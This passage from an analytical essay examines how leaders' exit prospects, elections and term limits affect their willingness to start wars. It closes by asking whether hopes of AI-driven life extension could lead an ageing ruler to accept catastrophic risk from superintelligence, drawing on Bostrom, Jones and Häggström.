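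The conditions attached to immunity also matter. In an earlier example, a leader valued office at 100, a quiet retirement at 40 and prison at zero, and a gamble would raise his chance of staying in office from 20% to 35%. The effect of immunity depends on when he would lose it:

| What happens if he loses office | Value of not gambling | Value of gambling |
|---|---|---|
| Prison in every case | 20 | 35 |
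| Retirement, but prison after a failed gamble | 52 | 35 |
| Retirement in every case | 52 | 61 |

He refuses the gamble only in the second row. Unconditional immunity doesn't deter him because he then faces no extra penalty if the gamble fails. So immunity should cover leaders who leave office peacefully and exclude those who first start a reckless war. It is hard to commit to that exclusion in advance, because people who want to end a failed war may have to offer the leader safety to get him out. Immunity also denies justice to a leader's victims, and a leader who counts on it may commit more crimes.

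Another approach is to make forcible removal less likely. Around 1900, Central American governments often sheltered their neighbours' exiled opponents and helped them invade, which gave a threatened president a reason to attack the host country. In 1907 the five Central American republics signed a treaty in Washington that required them to stay out of one another's civil wars and keep exiled leaders away from the borders. In an additional agreement, they promised not to recognise a government that had seized power by force until free elections had restored constitutional rule.

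The republics did not fight another full-scale war among themselves until 1969, when El Salvador fought Honduras. But presidents were still removed by force. Rebels with American support drove out Nicaragua's president, José Santos Zelaya, in 1909, and a revolt overthrew the president of Honduras in 1911. The United States repeatedly sent warships and marines to the region, which may explain the peace better than the treaty does. Still, the treaty addressed a motive for war that a prize or a pension would not have addressed, because a president who fears an invasion by exiles needs his neighbours to restrain them.

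### Asking how a leader will leave

An analyst should ask how a leader expects to leave office and what will happen to him afterwards before asking how soon he will lose it. Suppose two rulers each have a 30% chance of losing office within a year. One would hand over to a party colleague and keep his house and pension. On a cautious reading of the evidence, the analyst would halve the usual estimate of the chance that he will start a crisis. The other would probably fall to a coup and go to prison. The evidence supports raising the usual estimate for him by about a third, and by more if a conflict would clearly weaken the people who threaten him.

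Specific information should override these adjustments. An amnesty under negotiation, a trusted successor or a family already living abroad suggests that a ruler can imagine leaving office, while the arrest of senior officers, frequent changes of bodyguard or the trial of a predecessor suggests that he can't. If a ruler who can't imagine leaving also has a quarrel with a neighbour that shelters his opponents, the analyst should take the risk of war seriously even when war would make no sense for the country.

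## Reading the effects of elections and term limits

Unlike most rulers who fear a coup, an elected leader usually knows when he could next lose office. He therefore has a reason to want gains to come before the election and losses after it. That reason disappears if a term limit stops him from running again. Researchers have used term limits to study how much wanting another term affects leaders' decisions about using force.

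### The political business cycle

In *The Political Business Cycle* (1975), the economist William Nordhaus explained how elections can make governments short-sighted. He assumed that a government can lower unemployment for a while by stimulating the economy, that inflation rises only later, and that voters judge a government on its results, giving the most weight to recent ones. A government that wants to win will therefore stimulate the economy before the election and bring inflation down afterwards, since voters will have partly forgotten the pain of doing so by the next election.

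Suppose voters give full weight to the last year before an election and halve the weight for each year further back. In the last year of a four-year term, a government can stimulate the economy, producing a gain of 10 that year and a loss of 15 the next. The country loses 5 overall, but voters count the gain in full at the upcoming election. The loss falls in the first year of the next term, so it counts for only about 2 at the following election.

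The government in this example may hope to rule for decades, but it acts as if it had a short time horizon because the voters forget quickly.

Before the 1972 election, Richard Nixon pressed Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, to keep interest rates low. Nixon won easily, and inflation passed 12% in 1974, although a steep rise in oil prices caused much of the increase. Nordhaus, whose theory predicts that governments reduce unemployment before elections, found a marked cycle in unemployment in only three of the nine countries he studied.

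Later researchers looked at taxes and spending, which governments control more directly than unemployment. Mandon and Cazals (2019) combined 1,037 estimates from 46 studies and found little, if any, systematic evidence that national leaders manipulate budgets to win re-election. They found much clearer evidence that researchers selectively report results that show such manipulation, although this bias had fallen over the previous 25 years. *Political budget cycles and election outcomes*, which covers 65 democracies between 1975 and 2005, found that elections hardly affect fiscal policy in most countries. The exceptions include both young and established democracies, and in those countries the manipulation won governing parties slightly more support.

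An approaching election is therefore weak evidence that a particular government will sacrifice long-term interests to win it. The average may include a few governments that do so because they are in trouble, but an analyst would need evidence besides the election to identify them.

### Voters and prevention

Voters may still reward the wrong things even if most governments resist the temptation. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about 15 dollars of future damage.

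A president who pays for flood defences spends money that could have won him votes if he had used it for disaster relief. Most of the floods will come under his successors, and even if one comes during his term, few voters will notice the damage the defences prevented. Voters may have a sensible reason to withhold credit, since they can't easily tell useful defences from wasteful ones, but the president's incentive is the same whatever their reason.

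The study covers one kind of policy in one country, and the 15 dollars is an average, so an additional dollar might prevent less. The finding matters for high-stakes gambles because the safer course is often prevention. Voters may give a leader no credit for avoiding a disaster by turning down a gamble, but they can see any gain he passed up.

### Why younger mayors manipulated budgets more

*Old and Young Politicians*, by Alesina, Cassidy and Troiano, found that younger Italian mayors took a shorter view than older ones, even though they had longer careers ahead of them. The paper used data from about 7,000 towns between 1998 and 2013 and compared mayors who were younger than the runner-up with mayors who were older. All of them faced a two-term limit.

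In the year before an election in which they could run again, the younger mayors raised capital spending (on roads and buildings, for example) by 7 to 8 euros per resident, about a tenth of the average. The older mayors raised it by about 1 euro at most. Among mayors who had won by five percentage points or less, the increase was nearly 10 euros for the younger ones and close to zero for the older ones. Younger and older mayors spent similar amounts over the whole term, so age affected only the timing.

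Alesina and colleagues think that younger mayors cared more about winning because they had more of their careers left. In close races, the younger winners were about 43 on average and the older ones about 55. Being ten years older made a mayor about 7 percentage points less likely to win another term, partly because older mayors were less likely to run. Younger mayors were also more likely to move up to provincial office.

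The older mayors also had less education and more experience in elected office, which could matter too, although adjusting for such traits hardly changed the results. The extra spending may not have helped mayors win re-election, since the correlation between the two was not statistically significant.

An ageing dictator, by contrast, seems to neglect the future more as his time runs out. The two differ because an elected politician has to keep winning elections, and the more he values his future career, the more he will sacrifice to win. A long horizon therefore makes a leader patient only if he doesn't have to do something short-sighted to keep his job.

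### When in the term democracies fight

In *Election Cycles and War*, Gaubatz (1991) found that democracies entered more wars early in the electoral term than late in it. We would expect this pattern if leaders think voters will punish them for going to war, since starting early leaves more time before the next election for the leader to win or for voters to forget.

Studies of American presidents suggest the opposite. *War and the Re-election Motive* (Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder 2012) describes several. Bruce Russett found that the United States was more likely to start or escalate a dispute in a presidential election year. For 1953 to 1988, Gregory Hess and Athanasios Orphanides found that the yearly chance of war rose from about 30% to about 60% during a recession if the president could still run again.

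Part of the disagreement is about what counts as war. A country with a 30% chance of war every year would fight about three in a decade, so Hess and Orphanides must be counting much smaller uses of force than most people would call war. An air strike can be over in a week and may briefly raise a president's popularity. A large war brings casualties within weeks and perhaps victory only after the election. A president could therefore have good reason to order a strike but put off an invasion. The United States can also strike most countries without much fear of an attack on its own territory, which makes small uses of force less risky for its leaders than for others.

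The effect of an election also depends on how likely the leader is to win. In Valenzuela Correa and Smith's model, an election makes leaders more willing to gamble if they are likely to lose and less willing if they are likely to win. Gaubatz averaged over both kinds of leader, while Hess and Orphanides singled out presidents whose re-election was at risk because of a recession. But Hess and Orphanides's study covers only 36 years, and Zeigler and colleagues report that attempts to repeat such American findings with other measures or periods have given mixed results.

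Wars can also change the dates of elections. Britain went to war in September 1939, nearly four years after its last general election, and then postponed the next one until 1945. A researcher who measured the war's timing against the parliament's actual length would place its start before the midpoint, although the government had expected to face voters within about a year. A prime minister may also call an early election after a victory. Evidence from countries with fixed election dates avoids this problem.

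A convincing test would separate large wars from brief strikes and use opinion polls from before each conflict to estimate which leaders were likely to lose the next election. Without such a test, the most plausible reading is that an approaching election discourages long wars and may encourage quick strikes by leaders who are behind in the polls.

### What changes in a last term

A president who may lose an election in a year and one who must retire in a year both have short time horizons in office, but only the first can extend his by pleasing voters. Comparing leaders who can run again with leaders who can't therefore shows how the wish for re-election affects their decisions.

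Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2017), in *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits, and the Sustainability of Peace*, model two countries that can live in peace or attack each other. A surprise attack gives the attacker an immediate gain, but the victim fights back in every later period and both countries end up worse off. Each leader feels only part of the harm from war.

Let g be what a leader gains in the first period by attacking instead of keeping the peace, and w what he loses in each later period of war. Let d be the weight he gives to the next period compared with this one, between 0 and 1. An autocrat whom nobody can remove keeps the peace if

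d ≥ g / (g + w).

Now suppose that voters always keep a leader who stays at peace and always remove one who attacks. If z is the value of a term in office, the elected leader keeps the peace if

d ≥ g / (g + w + z).

If g is 15, w is 5 and z is 10, the autocrat keeps the peace only if he gives the next period a weight of at least 0.75. The elected leader needs a weight of only 0.5, because he fears losing office. In his last term he has no later term to lose, so he needs the same 0.75 as the autocrat. In the first of two terms he can lose only one more term, so his threshold is between 0.5 and 0.75. Peace lasts only if both countries' leaders are patient enough.

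In this model, a leader goes on caring about his country's gains and losses after he retires, at the same rate as before, so having less time left in office does not in itself make him more dangerous. A real leader may care less once he is out of office, and then a short time left in office would have an effect of its own. Following leaders through their last terms could help show whether it does. If only the wish for re-election mattered, their behaviour should change when they win their final election and then stay the same, but if the time left mattered too, their behaviour should go on changing as the end approached. Zeigler and colleagues use a record of whether a term limit applies in a given year, which cannot show this difference.

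Another assumption in the model is that voters punish leaders who attack. If war instead won votes, leaders in their last term would have one less reason to fight, and term limits would make leaders more peaceful. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether term limits make leaders more or less likely to attack.

### Tests that disagree

The three economists had already looked at the evidence in *Democratic peace and electoral accountability* (2014), using data on 177 countries from 1816 to 2001. An earlier version of the paper on their model, *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits and the Sustainability of Peace* (2015), uses the same data to estimate the chance that two countries have a militarized dispute in a given year:

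| Pair of countries | Yearly chance of a dispute |
|---|---|
| Two democracies without term limits | 0.16% |
| Two democracies, at least one leader in the first of two terms | 0.24% |
| Two democracies, at least one leader in his last term | 0.53% |
| Two autocracies | 0.57% |
| A democracy and an autocracy | 0.63% |

Comparing first and last terms is most useful because it can be done within the same country under the same constitution. Comparing democracies with and without term limits is less reliable, since term limits are common in presidential systems and rare in parliamentary ones. But the data do not record which country started the dispute, so the last-term leader's rival might have started it.

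Zeigler and colleagues distinguished the country that started a dispute from its target. They studied 48 democracies with term limits between 1976 and 2000, paired mostly with neighbours and major powers. In an average year, one of these democracies had about a 1% chance of starting a dispute with a given country it was paired with. If its leader could not run again, the chance was about 0.6 percentage points higher.

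The effect of a last term depended on the economy. In good years, being in a last term raised a leader's chance of starting a dispute by about one percentage point. A recession raised the chance by about 0.4 points for leaders who could run again. During recessions, whether a leader could run again made no clear difference. This fits the idea that facing voters restrains leaders in good times and tempts them to create a distraction in bad ones. Zeigler and colleagues acknowledge that it might also mean last-term leaders find a war harder to pay for in a recession. By "recession" they mainly mean output below its long-run trend, which is much more common than a shrinking economy, but they got similar results when they counted only years of negative growth.

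The basic estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level. A second method gave a clearer result, but both methods probably understate the uncertainty because the same president appears in many pairs of countries.

Carter and Nordstrom (2017), in *Term Limits, Leader Preferences, and Interstate Conflict*, reached the opposite conclusion. Using one observation per leader per year, they found that leaders who could not serve another term were less likely to start conflicts on average. The result held for leaders with dovish preferences but not for hawkish ones. It fits better with Chiozza and Goemans's argument for peace through insecurity, since most last-term leaders can expect a safe retirement.

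Jeff Carter's later *The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation*, which analyzes leaders between 1919 and 2001, suggests why the average effect is so hard to determine. Hawks were more likely than doves to start crises, and the gap was widest when leaders were politically secure. A leader who is safe from voters may be freer to do what he already wanted to do. If so, a last term makes some leaders more dangerous and others less, and the average depends on how many of each a study includes. This doesn't fully reconcile the results, because Carter and Nordstrom did not find that hawks became more likely to start conflicts in their last terms.

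Rivals may also take a last-term president's threats less seriously. Voters may punish a leader who makes a public threat and backs down, which gives a rival some reason to believe the threat. A president who can't run again has less to lose by bluffing. Haynes (2012), in *Lame Ducks and Coercive Diplomacy*, studied every militarized dispute that a presidential democracy started since the Second World War. The targets were more likely to resist when the president was in his last term, but this did not seem to affect how crises ended. A president who knows that others doubt his threats may make fewer of them, or have to use force where a threat would once have been enough.

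In *Presidential political ambition and US foreign conflict behavior, 1816–2010*, DiLorenzo, McBride and Ray (2019) tracked presidents' political ambitions each quarter and found that ambitious presidents were more likely to start conflicts. Causation may also run the other way, because a war can end a president's ambitions and leave fewer troops for starting another conflict. Harry Truman and Lyndon Johnson both gave up on another term during unpopular wars. Still, the result agrees with some of the election-year studies, and both suggest that evidence from other democracies is a poor guide to American presidents.

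### New leaders

An election often brings in a new leader, so a pattern that seems to come from the electoral calendar may come from inexperience or a change of policy. The calendar or the change of leader could explain the wars Gaubatz found early in electoral terms. Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager's study helps separate these explanations. It found that countries start more disputes after a challenger's party barely wins than after it barely loses. Both groups of countries had just held an election, so the date of the next one cannot explain the difference.

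A party new to office may want to reverse its predecessor's foreign policy, and its leaders may misjudge what other countries will accept. Zeigler and colleagues cite a model by the political scientist Scott Wolford in which foreign governments have a reason to challenge a newly elected leader to find out how firm he is, and the leader has a reason to resist even over something small, because giving way would invite further demands. The tendency Bak and Palmer found for older leaders to attract more disputes was also stronger early in their tenure.

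John F. Kennedy's first year shows both problems. In April 1961, three months after taking office, he approved a CIA plan, developed under Eisenhower, to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. The landing failed. In June, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev threatened Western access to Berlin when they met in Vienna, and in August East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. Khrushchev had made similar threats to Eisenhower, so Kennedy's inexperience cannot be the whole explanation.

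Rivals do not seem to make a similar distinction between presidents who can run again and those who can't. DiLorenzo and colleagues found that an American president's ambition was unrelated to his chance of becoming a target, and Zeigler and colleagues got mixed results for other democracies.

New leaders are not generally bad for a country. *Electoral Turnovers* (Marx, Pons and Rollet, 2022) applied the close-election design to national elections since 1945. Over the next few years, countries where the incumbent narrowly lost did better than those where the incumbent narrowly won, by 0.22 standard deviations on an index of the economy, trade, human development, peace and democracy. Perceived corruption also fell. Marx and colleagues think new leaders work harder because they still have a reputation to build. Because the index averages these outcomes, it can rise even if new leaders start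 more disputes.

Marx and colleagues also found little evidence that the challengers who won were younger than the incumbents who survived. This makes it less likely that a change of party alone explains the extra conflict that Bertoli and colleagues found under younger leaders in their study of age.

### What to note from the calendar

An analyst should write down when the leader next faces voters, whether he can run, how likely he is to win, and when the gamble's gains and losses are expected. Suppose a prime minister is ten points behind in the polls with five months to go. An air strike lasting less than a week might help him. An invasion would bring casualties before the vote and victory only after it, so the election is a reason to expect him to wait. If he were ten points ahead, he would have good reason to avoid both. The same check will matter for decisions about advanced AI, which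 some forecasters expect before several current leaders' terms end.

The evidence does not support raising or lowering the estimate just because the leader is in his last term. The analyst should give more weight to what the leader himself wants. His record in earlier jobs and his choice of advisers may be better evidence of this than speeches from his last campaign. He may now feel free to act against a neighbour if he has long called for it, but he no longer needs to threaten force if he did so only to win votes.

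A president's last permitted term may not be his last, so this is also worth checking. A president who hopes to change the constitution to stay in office still needs support, so he may behave as if he were running for re-election. He may also see a war as an opportunity because, as Zeigler and colleagues note, a conflict can give a leader cover for overturning the term limit.

A cautious adjustment would be to raise the usual estimate of the chance of a dispute by about a quarter for the first year after a different party takes power. Evidence from close elections supports an increase, but its exact size is a matter of judgement. The analyst should also consider what a rival might do to test the new leader, since the country could end up in a crisis its leader did not seek.

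### Arrangements meant to lengthen the view

Some countries try to protect long-term decisions from elections by giving them to officials who don't face voters, most famously central bankers. Governors of the Federal Reserve serve terms of up to 14 years, longer than any president can expect to stay in office. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation between 1955 and 1988, with no apparent loss of growth. But countries where the public hates inflation may be more likely both to choose an independent bank and to keep prices stable. And Nixon's pressure on Burns shows that legal independence does not stop a president from trying to influence the bank.

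Fiscal rules are another approach. In the Italian study, the difference between younger and older mayors' pre-election spending was smaller in towns with a balanced-budget rule. The rule applied only to towns above a certain population, so Alesina and colleagues could use a cut-off that mayors had not chosen. The difference was also smaller where mayors earned higher salaries, which suggests that pay, as well as rules, can change how politicians behave before an election.

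There is much less evidence on bodies that speak for future generations. Israel's parliament set up a commission in 2001 and let it lapse after its first commissioner's term ended in 2006. Hungary created a separate ombudsman for future generations, who took office in 2008, but reduced the post to a deputy's position a few years later. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations but has no veto. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a motorway that the commissioner had opposed. The first minister cited its cost and environmental effect, so it is hard to know how much the commissioner's opposition mattered. There have been too few of these bodies to compare countries that have them with similar countries that don't.

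None of these arrangements was designed to stop a leader from going to war. A central bank that can refuse to print money to help a leader win an election may still have no say over an invasion. To restrain a high-stakes gamble, an institution would need the legal power to delay or refuse it, and enough protection that the leader could not abolish the institution first.

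## Adding the prospect of longer life through AI

A successful war can bring a ruler land, money or a firmer hold on office, but it doesn't slow his ageing. Advanced AI could speed up medical research so much that doctors learn to slow or reverse ageing. A leader who gambled on AI and won might then live decades longer than he otherwise would, but if he lost, he might die along with everyone else.

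The prospect of longer life matters most for an old ruler whose hold on office is secure. In an earlier example, such a ruler needed a 77% chance of success before he would gamble on a war, because victory could end his 5% yearly risk of a coup but not his 15% yearly risk of death. If a successful gamble could instead remove his risk of death through AI, his combined yearly risk would fall from 20% to 5%, and he would gamble at any chance of success above 32%.

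### How much risk a longer life could justify

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out how much risk people alive today should accept from superintelligence if they cared only about the length and quality of their own lives. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at intellectual work. Bostrom has warned for years that it could wipe out humanity, and he still thinks it could. But he compares building it to a dangerous operation for a fatal heart condition, because a patient who refuses the operation will die anyway.

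In his simplest model, the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. A launch either kills everyone at once or succeeds and lengthens everyone's life. It raises life expectancy if the chance of universal death is below

limit = 1 − (years left without it / years left after success).

Bostrom puts the average person's remaining life at 40 years. If success kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, people could expect to live about 1,400 more years. The limit would then be 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

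The 97% follows almost entirely from the 1,400 years, which is an assumption about what medicine could achieve. Nobody has shown that any technology can keep a person's risk of death where it was at age 20. The 33% is a better guide for someone who expects AI to cure several major diseases but not ageing.

Bostrom notes that old people have more reason than young ones to want an early launch, but he gives no limits by age. Applying his rule to the Social Security Administration's life table for American men gives these:

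| Man's age | Years left without AI | Limit if success adds 20 years | Limit if success brings 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29.9 | 40% | 98% |
| 65 | 18.1 | 52% | 99% |
| 75 | 11.4 | 64% | 99% |
| 80 | 8.5 | 70% | 99% |

A leader's age makes a large difference to decisions about the gamble when AI might add a modest number of years to their life, but hardly matters when it might add over a thousand. Leaders of any age have few years left compared with a gain that large.

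These limits are high partly because the rule counts every year of life equally. Under the rule, a coin toss that would either double a person's remaining life or end it is an even bet. Bostrom grants that few people would take it. In a later version of the model, he uses estimates from health economics to make each additional year worth somewhat less than the one before. This lowers the limit for a man of 75 who would gain 20 years from 64% to about 53%.

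Extra years may be worth less to a ruler if he has to spend them out of power. Suppose a ruler of 75 expects to live another 11.4 years, all of them in office, and values a year in power three times as much as a year out of it. If AI would give him 20 more years but remove him from power, he would be exchanging 11.4 years in power, worth 34.2 ordinary years to him, for 31.4 ordinary years. He should refuse even if the launch were perfectly safe. Bostrom makes the same point about comfort in general: people who are satisfied and secure have more to lose than people who are poor or in pain. This applies to an old dictator who lives in luxury, even though he has little time left.

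### Whether to wait for safer AI

A leader can usually delay launching an AI system while researchers make it safer, but may die before they finish.

If life after success would be very long, the few years before the launch count for little, and what matters is the chance of reaching that life. This is the chance of living until the launch multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds. Waiting a year lowers the first by the person's yearly risk of death and raises the second. So waiting pays as long as the proportional rise in the chance of success is larger than his own risk of dying that year. If the risk of disaster is P and safety work cuts it by a fraction g in a year,

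proportional rise in the chance of success = g × P / (1 − P).

Suppose a launch today carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, and a year's work would cut that by a fifth, to 8%. The chance of success would rise from 90% to 92%, a proportional gain of 2.2%. A man of 50 has a 0.51% risk of dying within the year, which is less than the gain, so he should wait, and a man of 40 has even more reason to. A man of 75 has a 3.38% risk and should launch at once. The risk of dying roughly equals the gain for a man in his late sixties.

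The gain from waiting shrinks as the risk falls. If safety work keeps cutting the remaining risk by a fifth each year, the man of 50 should wait about five years, until the risk is near 3%, while a man of 65 should wait about one year and accept a risk of 8%. Both agree about the facts and want only to live as long as possible, so the difference is due to their ages.

Even the very old should wait if AI is extremely dangerous but quickly becoming safer. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a fifth each year, a man of 80 does best to wait about three years, until the risk is about 26%. A man of 50 does best to wait about ten years, until it is near 5%.

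The rule is less reliable when success would add only a couple of decades, because the year spent waiting is a noticeable part of the life at stake. If success added 20 years, a 75-year-old man facing the 10% risk would be roughly indifferent between launching and waiting a year.

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a system capable enough to launch exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with their work. In many versions of his model, it is best to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before full use. Even a ruler in a hurry to see AI built therefore has a selfish reason to allow some testing at the end. Whether he acts on it depends on whether he would let a bad test result stop him.

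### Why an impatient leader might launch later

In Bostrom's basic model, a leader who cares less about the distant future launches AI later. Most of the benefit lies centuries away, while a disaster would deprive him of the years he is about to live.

Someone with 40 years left might discount later years at 3% a year, separately from the risk of dying before he reaches them. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth only about 33 years of benefit to him now, and his ordinary remaining life about 18. The highest risk he would accept to launch now, if the alternative were never launching, falls from 97% without discounting to 44%. Discounting also lengthens the best delay. If the risk starts at 10% and falls by a fifth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of about five weeks without discounting, seven months at a discount rate of 3% and eleven months at 5%.

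When a ruler compares a gain now with a loss ten years away, impatience and the risk of death have the same effect, because both make the later loss matter less. They have opposite effects when a successful AI launch could greatly lengthen the ruler's life. A high risk of death is then a reason to hurry, because success would remove most of that risk. Impatience weakens the reason to launch, because an impatient ruler still puts little value on being alive in 2300.

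The effect of impatience reverses if success would immediately make life much better, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for the improvement. Suppose a year after success is worth twice as much as a year now. With the same rate of safety progress, a 3% discount rate raises the highest risk at which it is best to launch at once from about 10% to 14%. If years after success are no better than years now, the same discount rate lowers that figure from about 10% to 9%. A ruler in constant pain may fit the first case, while a healthy one who already has everything he wants is closer to the second.

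### Why extra years count for more than extra wealth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asked how large a one-time risk of extinction would be worth accepting for society as a whole if AI raised consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year. He then asked how the answer would change if AI also halved the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

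| How quickly extra consumption loses its value | Acceptable risk, growth only | Acceptable risk, growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (risk aversion of about 1) | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| Faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| Faster still (risk aversion of 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Jones considers the lower two rows more realistic. People who are already well off gain little from being richer, so they should not risk their lives for it. Even unlimited consumption would raise the acceptable risk in the middle row only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Longer life does not lose value in the same way. Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both change a person's chance of being alive.

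The value-of-office formula accounts for most of the higher figures. Jones uses a discount rate of 1%, so a life with a 1% yearly risk of death is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of benefit, and one with a 0.5% risk is worth 1/0.015, or about 67. Someone who gained only the longer life would accept a gamble with a risk of up to 25%. A man of 75 has 11.4 years left, which corresponds to an average risk of death of nearly 9% a year. Halving that risk gives a limit of about 45%.

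If this is right, an analyst should worry more about a ruler who hopes AI will keep him alive than about one who hopes it will make his country rich. But Jones chose his inputs to illustrate the forces at work, and he leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden's extension of the model, *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), adds that option, and an August 2025 correction to it showed that a pause is best for some of the values considered.

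Placing more weight on the future makes Jones's society more cautious if AI brings only growth, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, every later generation benefits too, so the acceptable risk can rise instead. In one version with very little discounting and unlimited consumption, it exceeds 90%. Jones also gives a simpler case in which the same number of people are born each year, nobody discounts the future, and doubling everyone's lifespan would justify an extinction risk of up to 50%.

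### One man's death and the end of humanity

Bostrom's timing rule gives a different answer for someone who cares about humanity's survival rather than his own. Old age kills individuals, but new people replace them, so only a risk to the whole species is a reason to hurry. Suppose that nuclear war, a pandemic or some other cause has a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, that superintelligence would remove this danger, and that safety work cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year. Someone concerned only with humanity's survival would then do best to wait until the AI risk has fallen to about 1%.

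At the same rate of progress, a man of 50 who cares only about himself should stop waiting when the risk is about 5%, and a man of 75 when it is about 25%. A government that thought a rival had a 1% chance each year of destroying it completely would stop waiting at about 9%, whatever its leader's age. AI Impacts argues more generally in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* that someone who risks humanity for private gain will take more risk than is best for society. Even a careful, well-informed old ruler would do this if he weighed the danger against his own death.

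The citizens' age also matters. If the ruler is 75 and the typical citizen is 35, the ruler's risk of death is many times higher, and he will want to launch while nearly all of them would selfishly prefer to wait. This agency problem differs from the earlier cases, in which an old leader discounted a disaster because he might not live to see it. Here he expects to share fully in the disaster but accepts the risk because he has fewer years to lose.

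### What the rule leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, a loss Bostrom himself emphasised in earlier work. Bostrom states openly that his paper is restricted to people now alive and leaves the interests of future people for another study. Häggström calls this "a kind of deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion as merely the result of a calculation. He insists that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish now and what he puts off.

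He also doubts that people have the preferences the model assumes. He expects that an ordinary person would accept less than a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He has no survey to support this guess, but it agrees with Bostrom's remark about the coin toss. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life for excellent health. This suggests that old people value more time even in poor health, which could make an old ruler want the therapies badly but also make him unwilling to risk the time he has.

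The rule treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Yet the gamble is worse for anyone who cares at all about the future, since it would probably leave nobody to rebuild. Jones acknowledges that his own model has the same feature and that many people would want a stricter limit on the risk of extinction. Bostrom has replied to critics that a launch raises life expectancy if the risk is below 97%, and that he is not saying people ought to accept a risk that high.

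Love for children and grandchildren is another reason to wait. Bostrom agrees, but thinks these feelings roughly cancel out across a population, because young people also love parents and grandparents who cannot wait long. They don't cancel out for a single old ruler, who may have several grandchildren but is unlikely to have a living grandparent. Suppose a man of 80 can launch at a 10% risk now or an 8% risk next year. If he cared only about himself, he should launch now, because his 5.6% risk of dying is higher than the 2.2% gain from waiting. If he cared as much about each of two young grandsons as about himself, he would use the average risk for all three, about 2%, and wait.

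Bostrom's calculations also assume that everyone gets the therapies. He mentions that people in the leading country, or those who take part in the launch, might benefit more, but leaves such inequalities aside. These inequalities matter a great deal here because a ruler can expect to be among the first patients. If the therapies reached only rulers and the rich, a citizen of 30 would risk about fifty years of life and gain nothing. In Jackson and Morelli's terms, the ruler would then have a very large political bias.

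Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes such a risk, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. He especially fears that policymakers will use Bostrom's paper as a guide. His main example is Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has written that AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade. A company head who can launch an AI system faces the same personal calculation as a president.

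Bostrom does not recommend a particular policy. He writes that nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives, and that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military projects. But he offers a slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability and slowing down before full use. A leader might easily remember only the advice to move quickly.

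These objections are strong reasons not to use the life-expectancy rule to decide what humanity should do, but weaker reasons not to use it to predict what a selfish ruler will do. Its usefulness for prediction depends on whether any ruler actually reasons this way.

### What rulers have said and paid for

On 3 September 2025, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, both 72, walked together to a military parade in Beijing. A live microphone picked up part of their conversation, and the state broadcaster's feed carried the footage (Global News, 2025). Xi remarked on being 70 these days, and his interpreter quoted a line of Tang poetry about how rarely people used to reach that age (AFP, *Open mic caught Xi, Putin discussing immortality*, 2025). Putin said through an interpreter that organ transplants might allow people to achieve "immortality", and Xi suggested that people might soon live to 150 (Troianovski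 and Buckley, *In a hot mic moment, Xi and Putin muse about organ transplants*).

This was small talk, and neither man mentioned AI in the fragments that news agencies reported. Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) points out that ageing affects the whole body, so replacing one organ after another is unlikely to stop it.

Russia's spending is better evidence of what Putin wants. About a year and a half before the parade, the Kremlin announced a national programme to develop technologies for longer life, with a budget of two trillion roubles. Hougaard (2026) reports in *Vilde meldinger* that the programme's work on a gene therapy against cell ageing became public in April 2026. An expert quoted there thinks the programme is also meant to help Putin stay president for as long as possible. The Wall Street Journal (2026) put its cost at $26 billion and described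 research on miniature pigs, printed organs and treatment with extreme cold. Meduza's *Vladimir Putin has talked about living to 150* (2026) reports that an institute run by one of his close friends helped set up a bank of blood samples from long-lived primates.

Yair Navot of ynet (2026) reports that Putin's elder daughter, the endocrinologist Maria Vorontsova, has presented her own plan for longer life. People would first live to 85 or 90, and scientists would then try to overcome biological limits.

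The programme also has a public purpose, because Russians die younger than people in most rich countries, so its budget doesn't measure Putin's private wish to live longer. The projects described in these reports are mostly in biology and medicine. They suggest that he takes longer life seriously and hopes to get it from research on organs, genes and cells.

Putin has come closest to connecting AI with longer life at a conference on AI development. He said there that people could probably live to 150, but that this would still be too little, just as there is never enough money, according to the Slovenian article *Tako dolgo si želi živeti Vladimir Putin*. Although the remark shows a desire to live beyond 150, it does not show that he wants Russia to build advanced AI sooner for that purpose.

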